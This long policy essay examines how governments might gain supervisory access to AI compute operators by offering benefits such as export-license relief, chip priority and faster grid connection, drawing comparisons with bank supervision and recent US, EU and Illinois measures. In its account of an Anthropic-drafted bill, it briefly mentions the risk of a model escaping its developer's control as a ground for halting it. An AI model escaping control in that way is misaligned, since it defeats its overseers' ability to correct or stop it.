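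Outsiders can't tell how often this happens because the agencies share their reports with the supplier's bank customers but don't publish them. In 2019, after a hacker stole Capital One's data on about 100 million customers from Amazon's cloud, two members of Congress asked the Financial Stability Oversight Council to consider putting the largest cloud companies under closer supervision. The council did not designate them.

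The examiners also have a narrow task. They can ask whether a bank's customers could still access their money if Amazon lost a data center, but they have no obvious reason to ask which AI developer is renting chips there.

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, gives European financial regulators broader powers to oversee technology companies that banks and insurers depend on. In November 2025 they named 19 of these companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and the data center landlords Equinix and Digital Realty. Regulators can demand documents, inspect premises and charge the companies for the cost.

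A company that refuses to cooperate may have to pay up to 1 percent of its average daily worldwide revenue for each day it refuses, for up to six months. For a company with $100 billion in annual revenue, that is about $2.7 million a day. But the regulators can only recommend changes to its service. If it doesn't follow a recommendation, national authorities can, as a last resort, tell banks and insurers to stop using it.

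Britain passed a similar law in 2023, and its detailed rules took effect in January 2025. The rules apply only to suppliers that the Treasury chooses. A year later the Treasury had chosen none, and a parliamentary committee criticized the delay. So a government can leave a supervisory power unused without repealing it.

None of these laws gives cloud companies a public privilege, yet the American one has lasted for more than 60 years. The companies put up with examiners because they want to sell to banks, and banks can't easily escape their own supervisors. In effect, the government uses the bank's charter to supervise the bank's supplier. It could do something similar for AI by telling banks, hospitals and power companies to buy computing only from operators that admit examiners. Amazon and Microsoft would probably comply to keep those customers, but a developer that builds a data center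 for its own models wouldn't have that reason to comply, because it doesn't sell computing to them.

### An Illinois law and a White House accord

In 2026 Illinois passed SB 315, which requires audits of the largest developers of frontier models, along with the safety plans and incident reports that similar state bills require. These are ordinary legal duties, so a developer must meet them whether or not it wants anything from the state. A company could perhaps avoid them by refusing customers in Illinois, but few would give up a market of more than 12 million people to avoid an audit.

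The Illinois law suggests that a state can impose regular outside checks on AI companies without first agreeing to give them a benefit in return. It is too new to show how well those checks will work. Audits are also less demanding than supervision, because an auditor usually compares a company's conduct with a written standard and then leaves. The law focuses mainly on developers, so it doesn't give Illinois a supervisor for companies that only rent out chips.

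The White House accord of September 2026 also calls for internal and external auditors to assess safety, but it is voluntary. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) lists the signatories as Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia. Amazon and Microsoft, the two largest cloud companies, are not on the list. The accord leaves room for later regulation, while Trump encourages the industry to police itself.

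Six companies therefore agreed in principle to some scrutiny without getting a formal privilege in return. But a company that later loses interest can stop cooperating without breaking the law. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, argued in December that Nvidia's recent conduct showed why Congress couldn't rely on such promises.

### Banks have weakened their own supervision

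Tarullo doubts that supervision works reliably even for banks, which should have the strongest supervision of all if benefits kept it strong. Most regulation has supporters who notice when it fails. Workers complain about unsafe factories, and people who live beside a river complain when it smells. But in ordinary times, few people want a bank to lend less, because borrowers want loans and insured depositors know the government will repay them.

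In January 2006 the banking agencies proposed guidance to restrain risky lending on commercial property. Members of Congress from both parties complained that the guidance would hurt economic growth. Over the next few years more than 500 banks failed, many of them after heavy losses on that kind of lending.

Banks can also see when a supervisor is too strict, but the public can rarely see when one is too lenient. Silicon Valley Bank had no chief risk officer for most of the year before it failed in 2023, and 94 percent of its deposits were uninsured. Supervisors identified some of its problems but were slow to act. The public could examine the supervisors' work in detail only after the bank collapsed.

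Tarullo adds that career incentives can discourage supervisors from exercising independent judgment. Examiners who follow their agency leaders' list of priorities are safe from criticism, while those who spend weeks on an unlisted danger may annoy their bosses and find nothing. This would be a serious weakness in AI supervision, because supervisors would need to notice risks that nobody had listed.

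Trump's appointees have loosened bank supervision further. In 2025, the Federal Reserve announced a 30 percent cut in its supervision staff. It also changed its ratings so that a large bank can count as "well managed" even if its governance is deficient. Examiners now need specific approval for reviews that compare the same practice at several banks. Tarullo expects few court rulings against supervision in the near future, partly because, he writes, the agencies have given banking interests "essentially everything they have asked for".

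The Supreme Court has also given presidents more control over the supervisors. In June 2026 it ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress can't protect members of the Federal Trade Commission from dismissal without cause. Tarullo thinks the OCC and the FDIC have probably lost similar protection, though another ruling that day suggests the Federal Reserve may keep it. Congress could no longer assume that a new AI supervisor would be independent of the president, even if the statute said it was.

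A benefit therefore seems to preserve examiners' access, though it doesn't guarantee strict supervision. Banks lobbied for gentler examinations but kept their deposit insurance and continued to admit examiners, so a later administration can hire more staff and tell them to be stricter. By contrast, after the repeal of the payment-app rule, the CFPB had no general right to examine payment-app companies as large participants in their market, and it would need Congress to restore that right.

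### What voters restricted in November

AI differs from banking in that many voters are already hostile to the industry. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states considered 41 local measures on data centers and chose new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot*. The industry won the other vote, in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people. Other trackers counted a few more measures.

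Some towns banned data centers outright, but many measures were narrower. A common one capped a site's electrical demand, typically at 25 megawatts, and some restrictions last only 180 days. WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities* reports that Piqua, Ohio, banned data centers and that its voters also removed three city commissioners who had approved one for Meta.

Money doesn't seem to have helped the industry much. Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) cites an estimate by the campaign group Data Center Resistance that technology companies and their allies outspent local opponents by about 100 to 1. The group has an interest in a high number, but the industry lost badly even if the true ratio was much lower.

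In an NBC exit poll, 56 percent of voters in national races said AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor in their choice. MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress* puts the share at 65 percent among Democrats and 39 percent among Republicans. The poll combined AI and data centers, so voters worried about electricity bills would have given the same answer as voters worried about dangerous AI.

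The local measures dealt mainly with power, the size of sites, public input, local incentives and the pace of approvals. They are good evidence that people want more control over where companies build data centers, but little evidence of whether people would support federal examiners reading customer records inside one.

### What the new Congress might impose

Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). One proposal now before them, Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act, borrows directly from banking. The proposal, so far an outline and not a bill, would require every AI company to hold a federal charter. *Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI* (Office of Rep. Pramila Jayapal, 2026) calls the conditions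 "a mandatory price of entry into the AI industry".

The outline would give AI companies a bank's duties without its privileges. Companies worth $1 billion or more would need approval from Congress, and every charter would need renewal after ten years. A company could own AI infrastructure or AI systems but not both, which would presumably force Google, Amazon and Microsoft to split. State laws would still apply in full. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) notes that the outline doesn't define "AI company", so it isn't clear whether a specialist cloud or a data center landlord would need a charter.

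Supporters see no reason to offer anything more. In Common Dreams' *Under Jayapal Bill, Every AI Company Would Need a Public Charter*, Lina Khan, who led the Federal Trade Commission under Biden, compares AI companies with banks, drug makers and nuclear operators, which must all meet public terms before they do business. But the government also gives two of these industries considerable help, through deposit insurance for banks and a legal limit on nuclear operators' liability for accidents.

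Other proposals would also impose duties and offer little in exchange. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would create a federal department to authorize and inspect advanced models, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. Senator Maria Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, wants enforceable safety standards, independent audits before release and prompt incident reports. Senator Mark Warner, who may chair the Intelligence Committee, comes closer to an exchange with a data center bill that would tie tax benefits to efficiency and sustainability standards. The law firm Crowell & Moring's survey of the proposals, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), also includes the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill on safety duties for developers.

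Democrats don't have the votes to pass most of this alone. They would need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most Senate bills require. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, so they would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 more votes in the House. Trump has written that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Until January 2029, he will also appoint the people who carry out any new law.

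Congressional committees can act sooner. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* reports that House Democratic committee leaders have asked five frontier AI companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours. From January, the new chairs will be able to back such requests with subpoenas. That could produce a lot of information without giving the companies any benefit in return, but a committee can't order a company to fix the problems it finds, and the committee's leadership may change after the next election.

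Anthropic has drafted its own bill. According to Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*, the government could block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to at least 50 people. The risk would have to involve a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, and a federal judge in Washington would decide. Anthropic called the proposals sensible and said it had argued for them since June. The bill would also protect the company from much broader powers to stop its work. Bankers had a similar reason to accept the reforms of 1933, when some of Roosevelt's advisers wanted to go much further.

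### Does hostility make a benefit unnecessary or impossible?

Congress probably no longer needs to offer the industry anything in exchange for duties that are easy to write down and check, such as registering clusters, identifying customers and reporting incidents. An October survey found that 66 percent of registered voters wanted more AI regulation, and companies that lost 40 of 41 local votes don't look well placed to resist. Illinois has already imposed comparable duties on developers.

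This argument is less convincing for examiners. Voters can see a data center being built and will know if the council breaks its promise to stop it, but they can't see whether an examiner asked the right questions about a customer in Singapore. The companies will notice every question. If AI becomes a lower public priority, or electricity prices fall, the companies will still have lobbyists working on the subject, much as banks did in 2006. The payment-app rule lasted four months once its opponents controlled Congress and the White House.

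The election may also have made it impossible to offer a benefit. FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) cites a Pew survey in which 58 percent of adults disliked politicians who supported building data centers near them. In Ohio's Senate race, the Democrat Sherrod Brown called his opponent "the face of data centers" and won. A senator who watched that campaign would hesitate to vote for a tax break for Amazon, even if Amazon had to accept supervision in exchange.

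Yet on 9 November, six days after the election, the outgoing Senate voted 73–25 to advance a bill that would change federal permitting and direct regulators to protect households from the electricity costs of data centers. The bill still had to go through amendments and a final vote, but this result suggests that many senators will consider making construction easier if their voters get something in the same bill.

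The local restrictions may even make some benefits more valuable. The National Law Review's account of the ballot measures cites early signs that sites with approvals and power already in place are gaining value as new ones become harder to build. An operator with a 200-megawatt project in a county that now has a 25-megawatt cap would concede a lot for a lawful place to build it. In 1865 Congress made it expensive for banks to refuse a national charter by taxing state banknotes, and local voters have now unintentionally put similar pressure on compute operators. But towns control many of the permissions, while the officials who want to examine the operators work in Washington. A town that agrees to a data center will usually give lower bills and less noise priority over AI supervision.

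Public hostility therefore probably limits which benefits a government can offer rather than ruling them all out. Residents would have little reason to object to a privilege that costs them nothing, and they might accept one that visibly lowers their bills. A subsidy for a company they already distrust would be much harder to defend, even if it paid for very good examiners.

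## Offering access to chips abroad

Permission to ship American AI chips to another country costs taxpayers very little, and it doesn't put a data center in anyone's town. The US government could therefore offer it to compute operators without angering the voters who restricted data centers in November. Companies already need a license from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, to send the most advanced chips to certain countries. This applies even to chips made in Taiwan, because they rely on American technology.

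BIS can turn this restriction into a benefit by offering to stop requiring a license for each shipment. Suppose an operator abroad has ordered 10,000 chips that it could rent out at $2 an hour each. If the license takes three months, the operator loses about $43 million in rent. An operator that expects several shipments a year might accept a lot of paperwork, and perhaps inspectors, to avoid the wait.

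The government also depends more on consent abroad. Congress can authorize an inspector to enter a building in Virginia with a warrant, but US officials can't enter one in Malaysia unless the Malaysian government and, normally, the owner let them in.

### Approving a data center in advance

BIS has long approved some foreign sites as validated end users, which can receive controlled exports without a separate license for each shipment. Nixon Peabody's *new data center validated end user authorization* (2024) describes how BIS extended the program to data centers in September 2024. A site could apply if exporters needed a license to send AI chips to its country, unless that country was under a US arms embargo. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *export license exception expanded* explains that a data center first had to meet strict conditions, and in exchange its suppliers could ship to it under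 one general authorization.

The process had six main steps:

1. The operator applied to a committee of officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy Departments. It listed the chips it wanted, the site's owners, and its current and likely customers.
2. It described its security, including who could enter the building, who could log in to the machines and how it checked its own suppliers.
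3. It agreed to let US officials review the site. BIS could also seek assurances from the host government.
4. If every member of the committee approved, BIS would add the site to a public list, and exporters could start shipping.
5. The operator kept records and reported regularly to BIS.
6. The committee could remove a site by majority vote, and exporters would then need individual licenses again.

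This offer is closer to the charter bargain than anything else the US government has offered compute operators. Officials would have seen customer lists and visited the premises, and they could have withdrawn the access to chips that an operator needed every time it expanded. But they would have been looking for smuggled chips, weak security and customers with links to foreign militaries, so an operator could have passed every review while renting chips to a developer that never tested its models for dangerous abilities.

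It isn't clear that any site completed the process. BIS publishes the names of validated end users so that exporters know where they can ship, and no data center is known to have been listed before BIS abolished this part of the program in November 2026. So the program shows what terms the government was willing to offer, but not whether operators would have found them worthwhile.

The older part of the program shows how easily a company can lose its status. In 2025, BIS announced that it would end the status of Samsung and SK Hynix, two South Korean companies with chip factories in China. The new administration considered the arrangement a loophole, though BIS didn't accuse either company of breaking the rules. An operator deciding whether to admit inspectors would want better protection against losing its status.

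### A larger exchange that never took effect

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS issued a much broader rule, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required a license to send advanced chips to any country, while reducing the burden for favored countries and companies.

According to Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* (2025), the rule sorted the world into three tiers. The low-risk tier, made up of the United States and 18 allies such as Japan and Britain, could get chips with few restrictions. The bottom tier of 25 embargoed destinations, including China, could get almost none. Every other country, including India and Switzerland, was in the middle tier and faced a limit on how many chips it could import.

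BIS set the limits in total processing performance (TPP), its measure of a chip's computing power. TPP is the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832.

A middle-tier country could normally import 790 million TPP through 2027, equal to about 50,000 H100s. Small orders didn't count toward this limit. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) reports that each buyer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a license.

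A company that wanted more could apply for one of two kinds of validated-end-user status. "National" status would have let it install up to about 320,000 H100s in one country by the end of 2027. Without that status, it would have had to share the national limit of 50,000 with every other large buyer.

In return, the company had to meet much tougher conditions. BIS (2025) required compliance with FedRAMP High, the federal government's strictest security standard for unclassified cloud data, along with checks on ownership, staff and suppliers. The company also needed a credible plan or a good record on human rights, and could have no ties to foreign military or intelligence agencies that the export rules restrict.

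"Universal" status was for companies based in the United States or certain allied countries. One approval would have covered their data centers everywhere except in embargoed countries. The company had to keep at least 75 percent of its controlled chips in the United States and allied countries, and could put no more than 7 percent in any one country outside that group. American companies also had to keep at least half of their controlled chips in the United States.

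The Diffusion Rule would have created much of the scarcity that made these offers attractive. Before the rule, a Swiss or Indian data center could usually buy AI chips without a license, so BIS would have restricted that access and then restored some of it in exchange for inspections and better security. Congress did something similar with its 1865 tax on state banknotes.

Unlike the tax, the Diffusion Rule didn't last. Several large American technology companies said it would hurt their business without making the country safer, though some AI companies supported it. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule. Most of the companies that stood to benefit most from validated status had been able to sell or build abroad without it, so they had little reason to defend the exchange.

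That day, BIS also warned that certain advanced Chinese chips had probably been made in violation of US export controls, and that even using one could break the law. The warning made it riskier for a foreign operator to buy Chinese chips instead of American ones. A government that wants to exchange chips for inspections can use such pressure without restricting sales to friendly countries.

### The rule since November 2026

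BIS withdrew the Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026 and put a new rule into force. BIS (2026) said the new rule was meant to stop companies from getting around export restrictions by renting computing power in a third country. Companies based in China couldn't buy the most advanced chips, but many could rent them from data centers in countries such as Malaysia.

National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) quotes the central provision. A supplier needs a license if it knows that a data center "is providing or will provide access to more than 12,000,000 'aggregate TPP'" to companies based in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. The rule also covers companies based elsewhere if their ultimate parent is in one of these places.

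Each H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so an operator crosses the threshold of 12 million with 758 H100s, or with 223 of Nvidia's newer B300s. A customer running 758 H100s at 40 percent of their top speed for three months could perform about 2.4 × 10^24 operations, roughly an eighth of what outsiders estimate OpenAI used to train GPT-4. The threshold is well below the scale of a frontier training run. An operator can't avoid it by splitting a customer's work among several sites, because BIS adds up the computing power of linked data centers.

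Chip suppliers must do much of the checking. Before Nvidia or a server maker ships to a foreign data center, BIS expects it to find out how the data center screens its customers and whether anyone in a listed country owns or controls them. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that if the data center can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes the supplier knows about a forbidden use. The supplier would then have to resolve the doubt, get a license or give up the sale.

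The rule also covers chips already in a data center. If an operator in Singapore starts renting more than the threshold amount to a Chinese company, BIS treats this as a new transfer that needs a license. Operators that were already doing this had 90 days from 19 November to get one. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that those who continue without a license may "face future export restrictions". That threat works best on operators that plan to buy more American chips. An operator with a full building and no plans to expand might risk continuing without a license.

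An exception covers computing power that customers use only for commercial recommendations, such as a shopping app choosing which shoes to show. The supplier must report the arrangement to BIS. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advises operators to check before relying on this exception, because the rule's introduction seems to require a license after 90 days anyway.

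A second part of the rule requires a license for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will divert them. American companies and their foreign subsidiaries are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. According to a separate article in the National Law Review (2026), these reports must include the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, any other end users, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date.

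BIS can use these reports to build a register of the chips that American companies install in the five countries. This resembles registering large clusters, the first and lightest of the demands on operators. But the supplier files the reports, even though the operator is the one that gets the chips sooner. BIS doesn't learn from the reports which customers later rent the chips, and the exemption gives US officials no new right to visit the sites.

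WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the exemption doesn't apply to the controls on customers. Microsoft needs permission to rent 1,000 H100s in Malaysia to a Chinese company, just as a Malaysian operator does.

WilmerHale also doubts that BIS has the authority to regulate everything in the rule. The bureau used to tell cloud companies that renting out computing power wasn't an export, because the customer received no chips, software or technology. It had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it power over such rentals. BIS issued the rule although Congress hadn't passed the bill. It now claims that its 2023 rules already required a license for some of these arrangements, such as supplying chips to a data center where a Chinese company uses more than half the computing power.

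Opponents may have trouble challenging this in court, since Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the usual judicial review of agency action. Many operators will also hesitate to sue an agency that controls their next shipment.

### The United Arab Emirates

The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) sets out a separate arrangement for the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Since July 2026, UAE government agencies and a short list of companies have been able to receive advanced chips there without a license. The November rule preserves this exception.

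Eight of the companies are American: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. The other two are G42, an AI company from Abu Dhabi, and its cloud business, Core42. Their approval expires automatically on 6 April 2027, and they'll need to apply again if they haven't become US companies by then.

Other companies can ask BIS to add them to the list. The Commerce secretary must decide within 30 days, after consulting the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. BIS considers US security and foreign policy, as well as whether the applicant can follow export rules and has done so in the past. An operator planning a large site would probably prefer a 30-day wait to the wait for a Federal Reserve master account, which has taken years for some firms.

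But the US government seems to be getting mainly an alliance and investment in return, with little supervision. BIS's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) attributes the country's better treatment to its military partnership with the United States. Mondaq's *BIS Eases Export Controls On The UAE* (2026) adds that access to the chips depends on the UAE's promise to make matching investments in American AI infrastructure. Unlike the 2024 program, the July rule doesn't make regular customer reports or on-site reviews a condition of approval. BIS does keep an export control officer in the country, and US officials may have privately obtained other assurances.

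Approved companies must still follow the separate restrictions on particular users and uses of the chips. Those restrictions now include the limit on renting to Chinese companies, so G42 needs permission to rent 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company, even though it is approved.

The table compares these arrangements by what each side receives.

| Arrangement | Operator receives | US government receives | Type |
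|---|---|---|---|
| Data center program, 2024 | Chips without separate licenses | Customer information, reports and site reviews | Exchange |
| Diffusion Rule, 2025 | Relief from new limits | Similar access, tougher security and control over where chips go | Exchange under pressure |
| UAE list, 2026 | Chips without licenses | Screening of companies, and investment promised by the UAE | Exchange, mostly between governments |
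| American companies in five countries, 2026 | Exemption from a new license | Monthly reports from suppliers | Small exchange |
| Limits on renting to listed countries, 2026 | No new benefit | Customer checks and control over large rentals | Duty |

The last row lists a duty because the operator gets nothing new in return. Still, BIS can enforce the duty abroad mainly because operators want more chips, so the duty depends on the same benefit as the 2024 program. But BIS now uses that benefit to control who rents the chips, and has given up the formal right to inspect data centers that came with the 2024 program.

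An operator that rents to Chinese companies must now apply for a license, and BIS decides case by case. BIS could offer quicker decisions to operators that open their customer records and accept site reviews. This offer would probably attract companies that rent to customers in many countries and don't want to argue over each one, though it would be less useful to a data center with only European customers.

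### Taking a share of the revenue

The Trump administration has also asked for money in exchange for export licenses. In August 2025, Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the US government 15 percent of their revenue from certain chips sold to China in return for the licenses they needed. Later that month, Nvidia told investors that the government hadn't yet put the arrangement into a regulation.

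If a company sold $1 billion of these chips, the government's share would be $150 million, enough to pay for 500 examiners for a year at $300,000 each. But the agreement gave the government no new right to see who was using the chips.

In December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a more powerful chip, and that the government would take 25 percent. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* (2026) describes the rule that followed in January, under which BIS would consider each license application individually instead of presuming that it should refuse. BIS (2026) attached several conditions, including customer screening and testing of the chips in the United States. These conditions provide some oversight, but they came from the licensing rule and didn't depend on the payment.

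The Export Clause in Article I of the Constitution may forbid the payment. It provides that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State". The southern states insisted on the clause because they exported much of their tobacco and other crops and feared that a northern majority in Congress would tax those exports.

The Supreme Court has enforced the clause strictly. In *United States v. IBM* (1996), it struck down a federal tax on insurance for exported goods, even though the tax didn't single out exports. In *United States v. United States Shoe* (1998), it unanimously held that a charge of 0.125 percent on the value of cargo passing through American ports was a tax when applied to exports. The Court rejected the government's argument that the charge was a fee for maintaining harbors, because a ship with valuable cargo doesn't necessarily use more of the harbor than one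 with cheap cargo. A charge of 15 percent of revenue has even less to do with the cost of processing a license. The export-control statute separately forbids charging a fee for considering a license application.

Defenders of the arrangement can argue that a payment isn't a tax if the company agrees to it. But the companies couldn't make the sales without a license, so their agreement may not have been very voluntary. A court might never decide whether the payment is a tax, because Nvidia had more to gain from selling the chips than from suing to recover the 15 percent.

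The administration later found a legally safer way to collect the money. In January 2026 it put a 25 percent tariff on certain advanced chips entering the United States. Warner Norcross + Judd's *BIS Revises Export Controls for Semiconductors and UAVs* notes that the tariffs accompanied the new opportunity to sell to China. Factories in Taiwan make the H200, and the licensing rule requires the chips to pass through the United States for testing, so the government can tax them as imports, which the Constitution lets Congress do. A challenger could still call this a disguised export tax, since chips for American data centers were exempt.

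The Export Clause doesn't stop the government from asking an exporter or its customer to accept inspections, because an inspection isn't a tax. So if an administration wants something in return for an export license, asking for oversight is legally safer than asking for a share of the sales.

### Data centers on American soil

Export permission is useful only for chips that go abroad. An operator that installs chips in Texas hasn't exported them, so it doesn't need a license from BIS. According to the National Law Review, the November rule doesn't cover computing power rented from a data center in the United States, even if the customer is Chinese. Many of the largest AI clusters are in the United States, so the benefit doesn't directly apply to the sites that supervisors would most want to examine.

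The government could reach some of them indirectly by making a company's foreign approvals depend on supervision of its whole business. Amazon would then have to decide whether its plans for the UAE were worth admitting examiners in Virginia. The universal status in the Diffusion Rule was a small step toward this, because it limited where in the world a company could put its chips. If Amazon objected that inspections in Virginia have nothing to do with exports to Abu Dhabi, the government could answer that a model's weights can move between the two sites in minutes, so weak security at one endangers the other. A company that builds only in the United States could ignore the offer.

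The government could also give American operators priority in buying chips. The GAIN AI Act, which Senators Jim Banks and Elizabeth Warren supported in 2025, would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China and other countries under an arms embargo. The Senate included it in its version of the annual defense bill, but negotiators left it out of the final law that December. Nvidia had opposed it, arguing that its foreign sales didn't deprive American customers of chips.

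The January 2026 rule adopted part of the idea for the H200 and similar chips. A company that wants to sell them to China must show that American customers have enough, and the volume it ships there can't exceed half of its US volume. But this helps all American buyers, whether or not they let anyone inspect their data centers. To make it an exchange, Congress would have to give priority only to operators that accept supervision.

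If this brought an operator 20,000 chips three months earlier, it could earn about $86 million in extra rent at $2 an hour, before electricity and other costs. The benefit would recur with each new generation of chips, so supervisors could withdraw it from an operator that stopped cooperating. It would go to the company that buys the chips, which usually holds the customer records too.

The biggest operators would gain the least from a guaranteed place in line for chips, because Google and Amazon design some of their own AI chips and large buyers can reserve supplies years ahead. Specialist clouds have less bargaining power and would value the guarantee more. But moving one American operator up the line may make another wait longer, so companies that refused supervision would have good reason to lobby against the program.

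An administration might try to give supervised operators priority for chips without a new law. The Defense Production Act, which the Commerce Department cited as authority for its 2024 reporting proposal, lets the president order companies to fill certain contracts first if national defense requires it. That could cover chips for a military data center. It would be much harder to justify for a commercial cloud whose main contribution to national defense was letting examiners read its customer records. Congress could write clearer authority, but once operators could buy all the chips they wanted, from Nvidia or another supplier, priority would give them no reason to keep admitting examiners.

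## Offering faster grid connection and sites

An operator that builds in the United States doesn't need an export license, but it may wait years for electricity. *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth* (Blum, 2026) describes power as the biggest obstacle to getting AI infrastructure running. A government that could shorten the wait would have something to offer nearly every operator, including Google and Amazon, which would gain little from priority in buying chips.

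### How a data center gets power

The electricity industry calls a customer a large load if its demand is big enough to need special connection rules. The threshold ranges from 20 to 100 megawatts in different laws and proposals. A 300-megawatt data center at full power uses about as much electricity as 250,000 American homes, so the local utility has to check whether its equipment can cope. The process usually has four steps:

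1. The developer applies to the utility. It gives the location, the power it wants and how quickly its demand will grow. It also pays a deposit and often has to show that it controls the land.
2. Engineers study the request. They add the data center to a computer model of the grid and test whether anything would overload, for example if a power line failed on the hottest day of the year.
3. The utility builds any upgrades the grid needs, such as a substation or a new line. The developer signs a contract and provides cash or a financial guarantee.
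4. The utility tests the connection and switches it on, often in stages as the developer installs its machines.

Suppose a data center wants 300 megawatts from a nearby transformer that can carry 400, and existing customers need 250 at the busiest hour of the year. The utility can promise the data center 150 megawatts immediately. The data center must wait for a second transformer to get the other 150, unless it agrees to cut back at busy times. Existing customers use much less than 250 megawatts in most hours, so a data center that agreed to this would rarely have to cut back by much.

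Waiting times for grid connections vary a lot. New facilities can take five to ten years to connect, according to an estimate from a House committee hearing cited by Mondaq. In 2024 Dominion Energy, the main utility in northern Virginia's data center district, warned that the largest new sites could wait up to seven years. A developer that finds a site with spare capacity will wait much less. Construction often takes longer than the connection study, because large transformers can take years to arrive and a new high-voltage line needs land and permits.

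### Where a government could save an operator time

The simplest offer is an earlier place in the queue. If a utility studies requests in the order it receives them, the twentieth applicant may wait a long time before an engineer looks at its project.

A quicker grid study would also help. PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern states, wants to study large loads and new power plants together in a single 12-month process. The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC* (2026) quotes PJM's claim that this should be twice as fast as the current process. PJM doesn't expect to accept applications until late November 2027, so even the first applicants might not have an answer before the end of 2028.

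Interruptible service lets a data center start before the utility finishes grid upgrades, as long as it cuts its demand when the grid is short of power. This could save years where construction causes the delay. Government can also provide land that already has a strong grid connection, such as a former industrial site at a federal laboratory, or speed up environmental permits for the data center, its power plant and its lines.

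### Power in exchange for money or flexibility

Regulators already make exchanges of this kind. In December 2025 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission and wholesale electricity sales, told PJM to write clear rules for data centers built beside power plants. Developers had begun choosing such sites partly to avoid the queue. Mondaq describes the four kinds of service that PJM must offer:

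- ordinary full service from the grid
- temporary, interruptible service for a customer waiting for full service
- a guaranteed but fixed amount of power
- a fixed amount that the grid operator can interrupt, at a lower price

A data center that accepts less from the grid therefore pays less or starts sooner.

In June 2026 FERC ordered PJM and five other regional grid operators to justify their rules for large loads or propose better ones. *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* (Sorg and Paullin, 2026) reports that FERC stopped short of what the Trump administration wanted. The Energy Department had proposed a federal rule for connecting large loads directly to the transmission system, a process states have traditionally overseen.

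Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026) compares the plans that all six grid operators have now filed. PJM would let a data center connect sooner if it can cut its demand within five minutes of an instruction. A data center that failed to do so once would lose the service for 120 days, and a second failure would end it. PJM wants to start offering these services on 16 March 2027, but FERC still has to approve them. New England's grid operator would require customers that want guaranteed service to bring new power supplies.

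The Southwest Power Pool, which covers much of the central United States, would cap what its other customers contribute to an upgrade at $500,000 per megawatt or $25 million, whichever is lower. If a 300-megawatt data center needed $90 million of new equipment, the other customers would contribute at most $25 million and the data center would pay the remaining $65 million over up to 40 years.

The White House has asked for similar payments without a law. In March 2026 seven large technology companies signed its Ratepayer Protection Pledge, promising to pay for the new power their data centers need and the lines that deliver it, even if they use less than they ordered. They also promised to hire locally and, where feasible, to make their backup generators available in an emergency. According to Mondaq, nobody can enforce the pledge, although state regulators may cite it when they set rates.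 Patel (2026) reports in *White House Expands Data Center Ratepayer Pledge* that the administration broadened it in July, as Congress worked to put the same idea into law.

The House's version was the Ratepayer Protection Act, which passed 417–3 on 16 September. It would have required state regulators to consider, but not adopt, charging data centers above 100 megawatts the full cost of the upgrades they need. E&E News' *House committee narrows data center energy bill* notes that Google and Microsoft supported the bill. CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs* reports that Senate Democrats blocked it because they thought it was too weak. The vote was 57–43, and the bill needed 60.

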